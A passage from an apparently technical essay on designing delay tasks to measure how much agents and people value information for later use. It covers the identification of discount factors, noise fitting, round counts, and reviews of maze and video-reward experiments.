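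When the monkeys saw only the chosen option's outcome, they relied less on the options' expected values with four choices ahead than with one (p = 0.016). When they saw both outcomes, Jahn and colleagues found no such difference (p = 0.66). This is consistent with the monkeys exploring only when it was useful, but a clear effect in one condition and none in the other doesn't prove that the two conditions differ. The monkeys also explored by making noisier choices. They avoided uncertain options overall and didn't reliably shift towards them when information was useful, so counting only choices of the less-known option would have missed their response.

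People may keep exploring even when they can see both outcomes. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) asked 163 adults to try to pick the largest apples from two trees. In each of 160 games, participants made three assigned picks from one tree and one from the other, then either one or four free choices. In half the blocks, they also saw the apple they would have received from the other tree.

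Participants chose the less-sampled tree less often in those blocks, but they still chose it more often with four choices left than with one (p = 0.003). This effect of the number of choices was not significantly smaller than in the ordinary blocks (p = 0.072). If the control worked as intended, participants were choosing the less-sampled tree for some reason other than a need for information.

Nussenbaum and Daw's preferred explanation is that people learn less from outcomes they only see than from outcomes they receive. On average, unchosen apples influenced later choices 0.77 times as much as chosen ones. Participants who learned best from unchosen apples reduced their information seeking most when both apples were visible. A person who knows she learns less from what she doesn't choose has good reason to keep choosing the less-sampled tree.

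The same shortfall could weaken the control in a delay task. Suppose, as a rough translation of that ratio, that seeing the result without choosing the option gives a person 77% of the information's value. In the running example with ten uses and no discounting, choosing the option would still add 23% of 1.5, or about 0.35, which is more than the 0.2 the person gives up by choosing it. The person would therefore still have the reason to explore that the control was meant to remove. A display that states whether the option is good or bad should leave less to learn than a series of apple sizes does.

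Nussenbaum and Daw mention other possibilities. People may take more risks when they have more choices left, or use the number of remaining choices as a simple cue for how much to explore. Random noise in people's choices could also contribute, because every game gave unequal information. If a person usually avoids the less-sampled tree, choosing more randomly will make her pick it more often.

*Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2025) reports initial results from 69 people, which suggest that people attend most to unchosen outcomes that are large or better than what they received. They may therefore learn more from a good unchosen result than from a bad one. The designer should check that people use both good and bad results, for instance by showing them the result without making them explore to find it, then seeing what they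 choose later.

### Building these controls into a delay task

A delay task needs a condition in which the agent can see the result but never use it. The designer can let the agent try the uncertain option as usual and then, after the same wait, offer ten choices between two unrelated options. The agent has to know this before it decides. Unlike the Horizon Task's single-choice games, this condition keeps the number of later choices the same, so an agent that explores more just because many choices remain will do so in both conditions.

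In the version that shows both results, the computer reveals the uncertain option's result at the same moment whether or not the agent tried it, and keeps the option available for later choices either way. If the ordinary task lets agents use the option later only if they have tried it, the designer has to drop that restriction here. Otherwise the agent may try the option just to keep access to it.

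The table shows what an agent with a single motive would do in each condition, assuming the motive is strong enough to outweigh what the agent loses by exploring.

| Condition | Wants information to use later | Curious about the result | Likes uncertainty | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful result, seen only after a try | Tries | Tries | Tries | Tries on some rounds |
| Useless result, seen only after a try | Refuses | Tries | Tries | Tries on some rounds |
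| Useful result, seen either way | Refuses | Refuses | Tries | Tries on some rounds |
| Two known options, one worse | Takes the better | Takes the better | Takes the better | Takes the worse on some rounds |

Real agents usually have several of these motives at once, so it helps to measure how much an agent will give up for a try as well as whether it tries. The designer can add an extra charge in reward for trying and find the most the agent will give up in total in each condition. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and ten uses also gets 0.3 from liking uncertainty. With no delay, it will give up 0.88 for the information plus 0.3 for the uncertainty, or 1.18. With a delay of ten steps, it will give up 0.31 plus 0.3, or 0.61. From the ratio of these totals, the designer would estimate γ at about 0.94. If the agent will also give up 0.3 for a try with a useless result, the designer can subtract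 that from both totals, which leaves 0.88 and 0.31 and brings the estimate back to 0.9.

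## Choosing the conditions and reading the results

Suppose an experimenter offers an agent one try of the uncertain option and says that the result will become useful after 20 steps, and the agent refuses. In the running example with ten later uses, an agent with γ = 0.9 would refuse because the information is worth 0.11 to it and it would lose 0.2 by trying. An agent would also refuse if it had a settled preference, was confident the option is bad, or ignored future learning. The experimenter would learn a little more from acceptance, since an agent that wants to use the information accepts only if its γ is above about 0.92. But an agent that likes uncertainty for its own sake might accept too.

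Adding a second delay lets the experimenter compare the agent's choices while keeping the cost and the number of later uses the same. If the agent accepts at d = 0 but refuses at d = 20, its reason must involve the wait. How much more the experimenter can conclude depends on what else they know about the agent.

### What a change of delay can identify

Economists face the same problem when they study people who choose repeatedly and whose choices affect their later options. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a researcher who sees only the choices and tries to recover the payoffs, beliefs and discount factor behind them. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of payoffs explains the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually assume a plausible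 discount factor, such as 0.95, or a convenient form for the payoffs, according to *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020).

A common remedy is to look for something that changes a person's future payoffs but not the present one. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance, in which patients paid 25% of each additional drug cost until their spending for the year reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only on reaching $2,510, while one who looks ahead starts earlier, even though today's prescription still costs the same. In a delay task, lengthening the wait, like approaching the $2,510 limit, changes future payoffs but not the present one.

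Abbring and Daljord showed that such a comparison gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. It has the form

r = γ × A(γ)

Here r is the observed difference in choices between two situations, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities). A(γ) is the difference in what the agent can expect from the next step onwards, which depends on γ because the agent discounts the later steps too. A weak response can therefore come from an agent that cares little about a large difference or from one that cares a lot about a small difference. In one numerical example, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data equally well.

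In general, only isolated values of γ solve the equation, and only finitely many if values very close to 1 are excluded. If the task ends at a known step and the earlier of the two choices comes n steps before the end, at most n values solve it.

The running example has the same ambiguity. The table shows the value of the information to two agents.

| Delay | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
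| 5 | 0.06 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The value of exploring falls by 0.33 for both agents between d = 0 and d = 10. If the experimenter knows that each agent gives up exactly 0.2 to explore, the agents are easy to tell apart, because the impatient one refuses at d = 10 and the patient one accepts. But if the agents may also like or dislike uncertainty by some unknown amount, the experimenter can rely only on the change in value between delays, which is the same for both. Adding a third delay, d = 5, distinguishes them, because by then the value has fallen by 0.28 for the impatient agent and only 0.18 for the patient one.

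Abbring and Daljord also found that a second comparison often leaves one value. In another of their examples, one equation has the solutions 0.17 and 0.90 and the other has 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With a limited sample, however, the solutions were 0.16 and 0.91 for the first equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the second. The equations no longer shared a solution, and the two closest solutions, 0.16 and 0.25, were at the wrong end of the range. Abbring and Daljord recommend estimating the full set of values consistent with the data. For a delay task, that means reporting every such γ, even if the values are far apart.

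If the agent's choices don't change with the delay, γ = 0 fits, but so does γ = 1, since an agent that doesn't discount loses nothing by waiting for the same ten uses. If the agent explores more as the delay grows, no γ between 0 and 1 fits, and something other than discounting is affecting its choices.

### Changing something other than the delay

In *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schneider (2020) found that researchers can identify a single discount factor by comparing two situations that have the same immediate payoffs and the same chances of what comes next, but different chances that some later option will be unavailable. In one of his examples, a manager who replaces bus engines keeps one spare. After using it, he may be unable to replace another engine in the next period because a strike has delayed the delivery.

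In a delay task, the experimenter could keep d at 0 and announce a 50% chance that the uncertain option will be closed during all ten later choices. This halves the value of the information, so the agent with γ = 0.7 loses 0.17 and the agent with γ = 0.97 loses 0.64. The loss rises steadily with γ, so each size of loss corresponds to only one discount factor.

In Schneider's model, an agent whose choices don't respond to such a change has a discount factor of zero. This conclusion holds only if the agent takes future restrictions into account. An agent that ignores future learning won't respond either, however much it cares about later payoffs.

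*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines what an agent's choices reveal about the payoffs when the observer already knows the discount factor and the amount of noise in the choices. One pattern of behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine the payoffs. With five situations and two actions in each, for example, there are ten unknown payoffs but only five independent choice probabilities. The observer can assign any long-run value to each of the five situations and still find payoffs that produce exactly the observed behaviour.

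They then showed that two sets of observations can remove this freedom. If two agents have the same payoffs but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, the observer can recover the payoffs up to a constant added to all of them, which does not affect choices. Each delay in a delay task is a different environment with the same payoffs. An experimenter who trains artificial agents can also vary the discount factor directly.

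The two environments have to differ enough that the calculation still works despite errors in the estimates. In the running example, an agent with γ = 0.99 values the information 0.014 less at d = 1 than at d = 0, a difference too small to detect in almost any data. At d = 50, it values the information 0.56 less than at d = 0. The delays should therefore cover a wide range.

Neither result recovers payoffs and patience without additional information. Abbring and Daljord's result requires knowing that some payoffs are equal, and Cao and colleagues' result requires knowing the discount factor. A delay task can supply this information because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can check separately what the agent believes and likes.

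### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extended this work to hyperbolic and other discount curves. Agents with these curves may change their plans as time passes, so the observer also has to assume something about how they handle those changes.

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a payoff of −1), exercise one step later (−16), and benefit one step after that (30). If a payoff t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it no longer does. A "resolute" agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" agent buys the membership but then goes home without exercising.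 A "sophisticated" agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never buys the membership.

They proved that, even with unlimited data, such an agent's behaviour generally doesn't determine its payoffs precisely enough to predict what an agent with the same payoffs but a different discount curve would do. This is true in nearly all environments if the two curves discount the first step by different amounts. An observer who watches an impatient agent refuse to explore therefore can't calculate whether it would explore if it were more patient.

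This limit applies to an observer who watches only one environment and treats any payoffs as possible. In a delay task, the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change the environment, so the result is a reason to test the agent at d = 0 instead of extrapolating from longer delays. Whether the agent is resolute, naïve or sophisticated doesn't matter in the running example. The agent has only one chance to explore, and in each later choice the option with the larger payoff delivers it immediately, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

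### Six delays, two costs and three further tests

A full design for the running example uses delays of 0, 1, 3, 10, 20 and 30, with ten later uses at each. The agent faces every delay both at the ordinary cost of 0.2 and with a subsidy of 0.1, which halves the cost. The experimenter pays the subsidy once, when the agent makes the try, whatever the result.

Three further tests are for agents that refuse throughout. In the free-information test, the experimenter reveals that the uncertain option is good and lets the agent choose between a payoff of 1 and the safe payoff of 0.5, with no wait. In the second, the experimenter convinces the agent that the probability of a good result is 0.3, then repeats the subsidised offer at d = 0. In the third, which involves no uncertainty, the agent can give up 0.1 now to receive an extra 0.15 on each of the next ten steps.

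The table shows what each kind of agent does if it makes no errors. The agent with a settled preference values the uncertain option at 0.4 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, so the agent never prefers that option to 0.5. The confident agent thinks the option has a 0.05 chance of being good. The agent with a settled preference, the confident agent and the agent that ignores future learning all have γ = 0.9. Every agent except the confident one believes the true odds from the start.

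| Agent | Delays at which it tries, cost 0.2 | Delays at which it tries, cost 0.1 | Good result shown free | Odds stated, cost 0.1, d = 0 | Sure gain for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, γ = 0.99 | All | All | Takes the option | Tries | Accepts |
| Fairly patient, γ = 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | Takes the option | Tries | Accepts |
| Impatient, γ = 0.7 | 0 and 1 | 0, 1 and 3 | Takes the option | Tries | Accepts |
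| Impatient, γ = 0.5 | None | 0 | Takes the option | Tries | Accepts |
| Extremely impatient, γ = 0.3 | None | None | Takes the option | Refuses | Refuses |
| Settled preference | None | None | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Confident the option is bad | None | None | Takes the option | Tries | Accepts |
| Ignores future learning | None | None | Takes the option | Refuses | Accepts |

At the ordinary cost, five of the eight agents refuse at every delay. Each agent has a different row, but telling all eight apart requires more than one column.

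### How large a subsidy can be

The subsidy reveals that the agent with γ = 0.5 values the information and that one step of delay is enough to stop it exploring. At d = 0 it values the information at just under 0.15, so it refuses to explore at the ordinary cost of 0.2 but explores at the subsidised cost of 0.1. One step of delay halves the value to about 0.075, and the agent refuses even with the subsidy.

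The larger the subsidy, the more impatient an agent can be and still try at d = 0. With a subsidy of 0.1, an agent tries if its γ is above about 0.4. This threshold falls to about 0.25 with a subsidy of 0.15, and to about 0.06 with 0.19.

The test no longer works when the subsidy is above 0.2. With a subsidy of 0.21, the uncertain option pays an average of 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51 on the try alone, which is more than the safe 0.5. Any agent that believes the odds are 0.3 and shares the experimenter's view of the payoffs will then take it at every delay, even if it ignores future learning. Its choices therefore don't show whether it values the information.

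The limit of 0.2 also depends on what the agent believes. An agent that puts the chance of a good result at 0.45 loses only 0.05 by trying, so a subsidy of 0.1 is too large. The same is true for an agent with a settled preference that values the uncertain option at 0.45 whatever the result. Both would take the subsidised option at every delay, as a very patient agent would. The useless-result condition from the previous section separates these two agents from the patient one, because an agent that chooses the option for the subsidy also takes it when it can never use the result.

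People may also infer something about an option from the subsidy itself. Someone offered money to try a restaurant may wonder what is wrong with it. If the experimenter draws the subsidy at random and says so, participants have less reason to read it as a warning.

### Telling the refusers apart

In the free-information test, agents learn from a reliable source that the unfamiliar option is better, without having to explore it themselves, as if a trusted friend had told the diners that the new restaurant is superb. Every agent then takes that option except the one with a settled preference.

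The result shown has to be good, because every agent refuses an option it knows to be bad. If the experimenter reveals results at random, only three rounds in ten will be informative, and ten good results will take about 33 rounds. The experimenter can save time by selecting good rounds for this test, as long as the stated odds apply only to the ordinary rounds. Either way, the test should come after the delay rounds, since a confident agent that sees a run of good results may stop being confident.

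An agent that doesn't believe the display will also refuse, so it will seem to have a settled preference. To check for this, the experimenter can use the same display to show which of two options is better when the agent has no prior reason to prefer either. If the agent doesn't follow the display there either, its refusal in the main test isn't evidence about its preferences.

Stating the odds then separates the confident agent from the one that ignores future learning. At odds of 0.3, the confident agent calculates that the information is worth 0.88 at d = 0 and tries the option. The agent that ignores future learning adds the subsidy of 0.1 to 0.3, compares the resulting 0.4 with 0.5, and still refuses.

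Saying "the chance is 30%" may not change a firm belief. With people, the experimenter can show ten cards, three of them marked good, and let the participant draw one without seeing it to set the option's quality. With an agent that learns from data, the experimenter can show past results. Suppose the agent's belief of 0.05 has the same weight as one good result in 20. After seeing six good results in another 20, it will put the chance at 7 in 40, or 0.175. With γ = 0.9 and no subsidy, the agent explores at d = 0 if it puts the chance above about 0.13, so it will now explore. If its initial belief has the weight of 200 earlier results, the same evidence raises it only to about 0.07, and the agent still won't explore.

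These tests don't distinguish an agent that ignores future learning from one with a γ below 0.4. Both take a good option when they see one and refuse the subsidised try even when they know the odds. The sure gain separates them because it requires patience but no learning. An agent that ignores learning but has γ = 0.9 values ten rewards of 0.15 at 0.88, so it gives up 0.1 to get them. An agent with γ = 0.3 values them at 0.06, so it refuses.

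### Fitting a model to noisy choices

Real agents don't switch cleanly from always exploring to never exploring. The usual way to allow for this is a logit or softmax model, which for a delay task gives

P(try) = 1/(1 + e^(−[V(d) − c]/σ))

V(d) is the value of the information at delay d, c is the cost after any subsidy or fee, and σ is the amount of noise. When V(d) equals c, the agent tries half the time. Choices are almost perfectly consistent when σ is close to 0 and approach 50/50 when σ is very large. The experimenter looks for the γ and σ that make the observed choices most probable.

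Rawat and Rust explain that economists and machine learning researchers interpret this formula differently. In economics, the agent always chooses what is best for it at that moment, and its choices look random only because it responds to things the researcher can't see. Machine learning researchers assume the agent prefers to vary its choices. The fit is the same under both interpretations, so an estimate of σ doesn't by itself show that an agent is careless.

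*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that multiplying all payoffs by the same number and adjusting the noise to match can leave the predicted choices exactly the same. The experimenter therefore has to fix the unit of payoff, for instance by assuming that one point in the task is worth one unit to the agent. The same review warns that if the model omits something that affects the agent, such as a mistaken belief or a constraint, the fitted payoffs may include its effect.

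*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that some quantities don't depend on such choices of unit, because they are the same for all payoffs that fit the data. One is the delay at which the agent tries half the time. Experimenters can read it directly from the choices, so it belongs in a study's report whatever model they fit.

The trade-off between noise and discounting is less exact but causes more trouble. The table shows how often two agents try the option when the cost is 0.2.

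| Delay | γ = 0.9, σ = 0.2 | γ = 0.95, σ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 39% | 64% |
| 30 | 31% | 53% |

Twenty rounds at each delay are too few to tell these agents apart at d = 0 and d = 5, where their expected numbers of tries differ by less than one. An experimenter who tested only those delays might report either the lower γ or the higher one. The agents become distinguishable only at longer delays, so the range of delays has to extend past the point where the rate of exploring falls below one half.

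Testing a second cost also helps, because it lets the experimenter estimate the noise, σ, without knowing γ. At every delay, changing the cost shifts the log-odds of trying by the size of the change divided by σ. An extra fee of 0.4 at d = 5 lowers the less noisy agent's rate from 83% to 40% and the noisier agent's from 87% to 69%. The subsidy of 0.1 has a similar but much weaker effect, and the subsidy can't be raised above 0.2. A fee is therefore the better second cost for agents that explore at many delays, while a subsidy suits agents that hardly explore at all.

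The formula assumes that the agent has finished learning the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who tries to infer preferences from an agent that is still improving. They proved that some methods work for certain kinds of learner and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. A delay study can avoid the problem by fitting the formula only to rounds after the agent's behaviour has stopped changing.

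Each agent also needs its own fit. If half of a group stops exploring after d = 1 and the other half after d = 20, the group explores half the time at every delay in between. A single fit to the whole group would look like one very noisy agent, even though each agent may be perfectly consistent.

### How many rounds

An experimenter needs many rounds to support the claim that an agent never explores. If the agent tries the exploratory option with probability p in each round, the chance of seeing no tries in n rounds is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence. For 20 rounds that rate is about 14%, so an agent that refuses 20 times in a row may still explore about one time in seven.

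| Rounds, all refused | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Adding up rounds from different delays doesn't solve this. An agent that refuses to explore in all 20 rounds at each of five delays has refused 100 times, which puts its average exploration rate below about 3%. But its rate at d = 0 could still be 14%. An impatient agent is most likely to explore at d = 0, so it makes sense to put more rounds there than at any other delay.

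The rounds also have to be independent. If a program always responds the same way to the same input, repeating that input still provides only one observation. If 20 people each refuse once, the 14% limit applies to the share of tries in the population, not to any one person.

Someone who occasionally tries the uncertain option may still have a settled preference for the known one. A person who presses a button at random in 10% of rounds will choose the uncertain option by accident in 5% of all rounds, and has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 rounds. Researchers should compare how often participants try the uncertain option with their error rate in rounds where both options are known.

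Detecting a difference between two delays can take far more rounds. With σ = 0.2, the agent with γ = 0.5 and the subsidised cost of 0.1 tries the option 56% of the time at d = 0 and 47% at d = 1. An experimenter needs about 450 rounds at each delay for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. With σ = 0.05, the same agent's rates are 73% and 38%, and about 30 rounds at each delay are enough.

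Making all the payoffs four times as large may reduce the noise to a quarter of its original size relative to the stakes. This works if the noise stays the same in points but not if it grows in proportion to the payoffs, so a short pilot at both payoff sizes is worthwhile.

### A decision procedure

The following steps apply to one agent that has passed the memory and learning checks. The agent "explores" if it chooses the exploratory option more often than its error rate can explain.

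1. Offer the try at d = 0 at the ordinary cost. If the agent explores, go to step 2. If it refuses, go to step 4.
2. Lengthen the delay, keeping the number of later uses the same. If exploring falls, go to step 3. If it doesn't, offer a try whose result is useless. An agent that takes this as well is curious, likes uncertainty or expects to gain from the try itself. One that refuses it is too patient for the delays tested, and in the running example exploring at d = 30 puts its γ above about 0.94.
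3. Repeat the delays at a second cost and fit γ and σ together. Report the delay at which the agent explores half the time and every γ that fits. If no γ fits, or if the two costs give different answers, try another discount curve or look for a cause other than discounting.
4. Add a subsidy that is smaller than the loss from trying. If the agent now explores at d = 0 and stops at a longer delay, it is impatient, and step 3 gives its γ. If it takes the option at every delay, offer the useless result as in step 2. If it still refuses at d = 0, go to step 5.
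5. Show the agent a good result free of charge. If it refuses the option and has shown elsewhere that it believes the display, it has a settled preference. If it takes the option, go to step 6.
6. State the odds credibly and repeat the subsidised offer at d = 0. An agent that now explores had been too pessimistic about the option. Its patience is still unknown, so return to step 1 with the odds stated. If it refuses, go to step 7.
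7. Offer the sure gain at the same cost. An agent that accepts cares about later payoffs but ignores future learning. One that refuses is too impatient for the subsidy to reveal, and the experimenter can raise the subsidy towards 0.2 and repeat step 4.

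## What delay experiments with people have found

In a delay test, participants must give something up when they explore, and only the point at which the information becomes useful is delayed. Two sets of experiments with people come close to this. In one, the information lay one, two or three steps away, but participants gave up nothing to get it. In the other, exploring usually lowered a participant's chance of watching a video instead of doing a dull task, but the delay postponed that loss as well as the later gains. Several other studies did not vary the delay. They compared exploration with impatience about money or examined how far ahead people look when they explore.

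### A maze with nothing to win

In *On the computational principles underlying human exploration* (Fox, Dan and Loewenstein, 2023), online participants explored a maze of rooms by clicking on doors. Each room had its own background picture and a title in Armenian letters, which gave no hint of the layout. There were no points or prizes. Participants were asked to "understand how the rooms are connected" and knew that a test at the end would check how quickly they could get from one room to another.

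Every pass through the maze began in the same room, which had two doors. Each door led to a room with further doors. These two rooms had seven further doors in total, split 4:3, 5:2 or 6:1 depending on the group. Every room after that had a single door, until the participant reached a dead end and returned to the start. Each participant made 20 passes through one maze.

A participant who only counted how often she had used each door would use the two starting doors equally often. If she also considered what lay behind them, she would more often choose the side with more left to discover. The last column of the table shows how often she would choose that side if she wanted to use all seven inner doors equally.

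| Split of inner doors | Participants | Choices of the richer side (95% interval) | Same, "good" explorers only | Needed to use all inner doors equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:3 | 161 | 0.507 (0.472–0.541) | No significant preference | 0.571 |
| 5:2 | 120 | 0.549 (0.506–0.592) | 0.597 | 0.714 |
| 6:1 | 137 | 0.572 (0.528–0.617) | 0.612 | 0.857 |

What lay behind the doors influenced people's choices only slightly. Even in the 6:1 maze, people chose the richer side on 57% of passes. The 5:2 and 6:1 groups both differed reliably from the 4:3 group but not from each other (p = 0.17).

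Choosing a door in the room with many doors is an ordinary bandit problem, and a systematic explorer avoids the door she took last time. Fox and colleagues therefore called participants "good" explorers, as in the table, if they seemed to explore this way, repeating their last door less often than chance. They called the rest "poor" explorers. In this experiment, only the good explorers showed a significant preference for the richer side.

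Fox and colleagues concede that the division is crude. Someone picking at random among five doors on ten visits would have nine chances to repeat a door, and would count as a good explorer about 44% of the time. The good group therefore probably includes people who chose at random, which would make the systematic explorers' preference look weaker than it was.

The second experiment tested the effect of delay by putting the two inner rooms one, two or three steps from the start. It had 634 new participants and kept the split at 5:2. Among the good explorers, the preference for the richer side was weaker when the rooms were further away. Fox and colleagues concluded that people discount information that lies further ahead, much as they discount later rewards. The poor explorers also favoured the richer side, although they had shown no significant preference in the first experiment.

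### The exploration-value model

To explain these results, Fox and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm for learning about rewards. Their simulated agent keeps an exploration value E for each door, which stands for how much it still has to learn by going that way. Every value starts at 1. When the agent takes door a in room s, then door a′ in the next room s′, it updates the earlier door's value:

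E(s, a) ← E(s, a) + η × [−E(s, a) + γE(s′, a′)]

The term −E(s, a) lowers the value because the agent has used that door once more. The term γE(s′, a′) adds back part of what remains to be learned further on. The learning rate is η, and the discount factor γ applies to information, not to reward. A dead end has a value of 0. The agent chooses among the doors in a room with probabilities proportional to e^(βE), so a higher β makes it favour doors with higher values more consistently.

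With γ = 0, a door's value after n uses is (1 − η)^n, which depends only on the number of uses. With a higher γ, a door keeps its value longer if it leads to many untried doors.

With the settings from Fox and colleagues' simulations (η = 0.9 and γ = 0.6), both starting doors in the 6:1 maze have a value of 0.64 after one visit to each side. On a second visit to the richer side, the agent picks an untried inner door, which still has a value of 1, so the starting door's value drops only to 0.60. On a second visit to the poorer side, it has to reuse the only inner door, which now has a value of 0.64, so the starting door's value drops to 0.41. With β = 5, the agent then picks the richer side 73% of the time.

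Discounting makes this difference smaller at greater depth. With γ = 0.6, an untried door counts for 0.6 if it is one step away, 0.36 at two steps and 0.22 at three. In the simulations, the preference for the richer side grew with the imbalance between the rooms and shrank with depth, as it did among the good explorers. But Fox and colleagues did not fit the model to individual participants, so 0.6 is not an estimate of how steeply people discount information.

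The update above passes information back one room at a time, so slow learning alone could make this agent look impatient, as it did with the TD(0) agent. Fox and colleagues also simulated a version that passes information back along the whole path at once. That version learns about equally fast at all three depths, but its preference still peaks lower when the rooms are further away.

The good explorers looked more like this second version. At greater depth, their preference peaked at a lower level but took no noticeably longer to develop. This counts against slow learning as the reason for the weaker preference, though not very strongly, because it rests on smoothed curves for groups of 84 to 92 people. It also doesn't rule out forgetting, because a participant who often forgot which starting door led to the five-door room would show a weaker preference throughout, without necessarily taking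 longer to reach her peak.

Participants were faster than either version of the model. On average, the good explorers favoured the richer side from the third pass onwards. Fox and colleagues suggest that people noticed how many doors each inner room had, which takes one visit per room, whereas the model has to learn this by using the doors.

The good explorers' preference also faded. After rising to a peak over the early passes, it settled at a lower level between the tenth and twentieth, when there was little left to discover. In the model the preference disappears completely, but in people a small one remained. A delay task that keeps using the same uncertain option would also show this decline, because participants have less and less need for information about it. Drawing a new option for every round and mixing the delays within a session keeps the decline from being mistaken for an effect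 of delay.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside the paper by Fox and colleagues. The reviewers called the task clever and well organised but doubted that the evidence supported the conclusions.

One reviewer pointed out that the main claims rest on 452 good explorers out of 1,052 participants analysed and 1,336 who finished the study. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 451.) Many of those left out did no better than chance on the final test. Fox and colleagues also excluded anyone who had not chosen each starting door at least twice, which removes people with an extreme preference for one side. The results therefore show that some people take account of information several steps ahead, but are weaker evidence of how common this is.

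The same reviewer thought that the study had too few participants to detect the differences it was looking for. Judging by the width of the published intervals, an experimenter would need roughly 2,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as small as the one between the 5:2 and 6:1 groups, which had 120 and 137 people. The reviewer suggested larger contrasts, such as 15 doors against 2, and more passes. Between 20% and 30% of participants had made about 42 passes, but Fox and colleagues analysed only the first 20.

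All three reviewers criticised how the paper tested its model. Fox and colleagues compared the model's results with people's only by their general shape and did not test the model against rivals. One reviewer said that the model doesn't measure uncertainty. Its values start high and fall with use, which is a well-known way to make a reward-learning agent try everything. Another reviewer thought it somewhat circular to use one measure of exploration to select people for an analysis of exploration, and asked whether the good group's results came from a few people who almost never repeated a door.

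In March 2026, eLife's page for the paper still marked it as not revised and showed no reply to the reviews.

### What the maze can't show about paying to explore

Participants in the maze gave up no reward by going to the richer side. This was meant to remove the conflict between learning and earning, but it also means the experiment can't show how much reward people would give up for information, or at what delay they would stop giving up any. The 57% preference for the richer side might disappear if going there slightly reduced their reward.

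Without a penalty, discounting alone can't explain the effect of depth either. The richer side offers more to discover at every depth, and discounting shrinks both sides' amounts by the same factor. An agent that always chose the larger amount would therefore go to the richer side on every pass, however far away the rooms were. An agent's preference for that side weakens with depth only if its choices are noisy and the noise has more effect as the difference between the amounts shrinks.

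Suppose the two sides differ in exploration value by 0.2 at one step, and γ = 0.6 reduces the difference to 0.12 and then 0.072 as the depth increases. With β = 5, the agent chooses the side with more exploration value 73%, 65% and 59% of the time. An agent that didn't discount at all would make the same choices if deeper mazes confused it more, lowering its β from 5 to 3 and then to 1.8. The experiment's results couldn't distinguish these agents because it didn't measure how noisy people's choices were at each depth, for example by having them choose between known options.

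Participants could not use what they learned until the test at the end, after all 20 passes. Someone who explored only to do well in the test therefore had no reason to care whether a room was one step or three steps away. If the effect of depth is real discounting, people were probably discounting the satisfaction of discovering something rather than its later usefulness. Fox and colleagues leave open how people trade off exploration against reward in environments like this.

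The maze would become a delay test if the experimenter charged a fee on the richer side, paid for good performance on a later task that uses what was found there, and lengthened the time before that task begins. The door numbers should appear beside each starting door so that nobody has to remember which side is richer.

### Waiting for a video

In an experiment by Rich and Gureckis, people had to give something up to explore. The researchers had noticed that people often seem to explore too little in everyday life, whereas in the laboratory they explore too little in some tasks and too much in others. Present bias could explain the difference, because many laboratory tasks offer no immediate reward. Rich and Gureckis note in a conference abstract, *Does a present bias influence exploratory choice?*, that participants usually earn tokens and exchange them for money at the end, so the timing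 of rewards plays no part in the decision.

They therefore used rewards that people consume on the spot. In each 30-second work period of the experiment, the participant either watched a video she liked or did the tedious task of moving on-screen sliders to the number 50. A machine determined which by spinning a wheel that was partly gold and partly black. If the wheel stopped on gold, she got the video.

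Before each spin, the participant could keep the current wheel or try a new one, which might have more gold or less. The new wheel appeared as soon as she chose it. If it had more gold than the old one, the machine kept it for later spins. Trying a new wheel therefore risked a worse chance of a video now for possibly better chances later. The machine occasionally reset to a new starting wheel so that participants had a reason to keep exploring.

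One group experienced each outcome immediately and the other after a delay. Present bias discourages exploration only when the loss is immediate, so Rich and Gureckis predicted that the delayed group would explore more.

The first experiment had 40 online participants and a delay of a little over two minutes. The second had 100 participants, of whom 90 remained after a check that they understood the instructions. Rich and Gureckis registered the plan for the second experiment in advance and ran it in person. They also raised the delay to about five minutes, added bursts of static to the slider task and let participants switch freely between videos.

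Neither experiment found a clear effect of delay. The 95% intervals for the effect, in the units of their statistical model, ran from −0.58 to 0.73 in the first experiment and from −0.11 to 0.61 in the second. These intervals are wide, and the second doesn't rule out a large effect in the predicted direction. If people in the immediate group tried a new wheel half the time when the current wheel was of average quality, the second experiment would be compatible with any rate from about 45% to 77% in the delayed group.

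### Why the null result says little about impatience

The delay in these experiments differed from the one in a delay test. The participant saw the new wheel at once, and in the second experiment she could use it on her next choice. Only the videos and slider tasks came later, whether or not she had explored. Such a delay doesn't change an exponential discounter's choices, so even a precise result would have measured present bias rather than patience in general.

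An experimenter could change the task to postpone only the benefit. The outcome of the first spin would follow immediately. The machine would then lock for *d* work periods, during which everybody would do the slider task with the wheel still on display. After that, the participant would get a fixed number of further spins.

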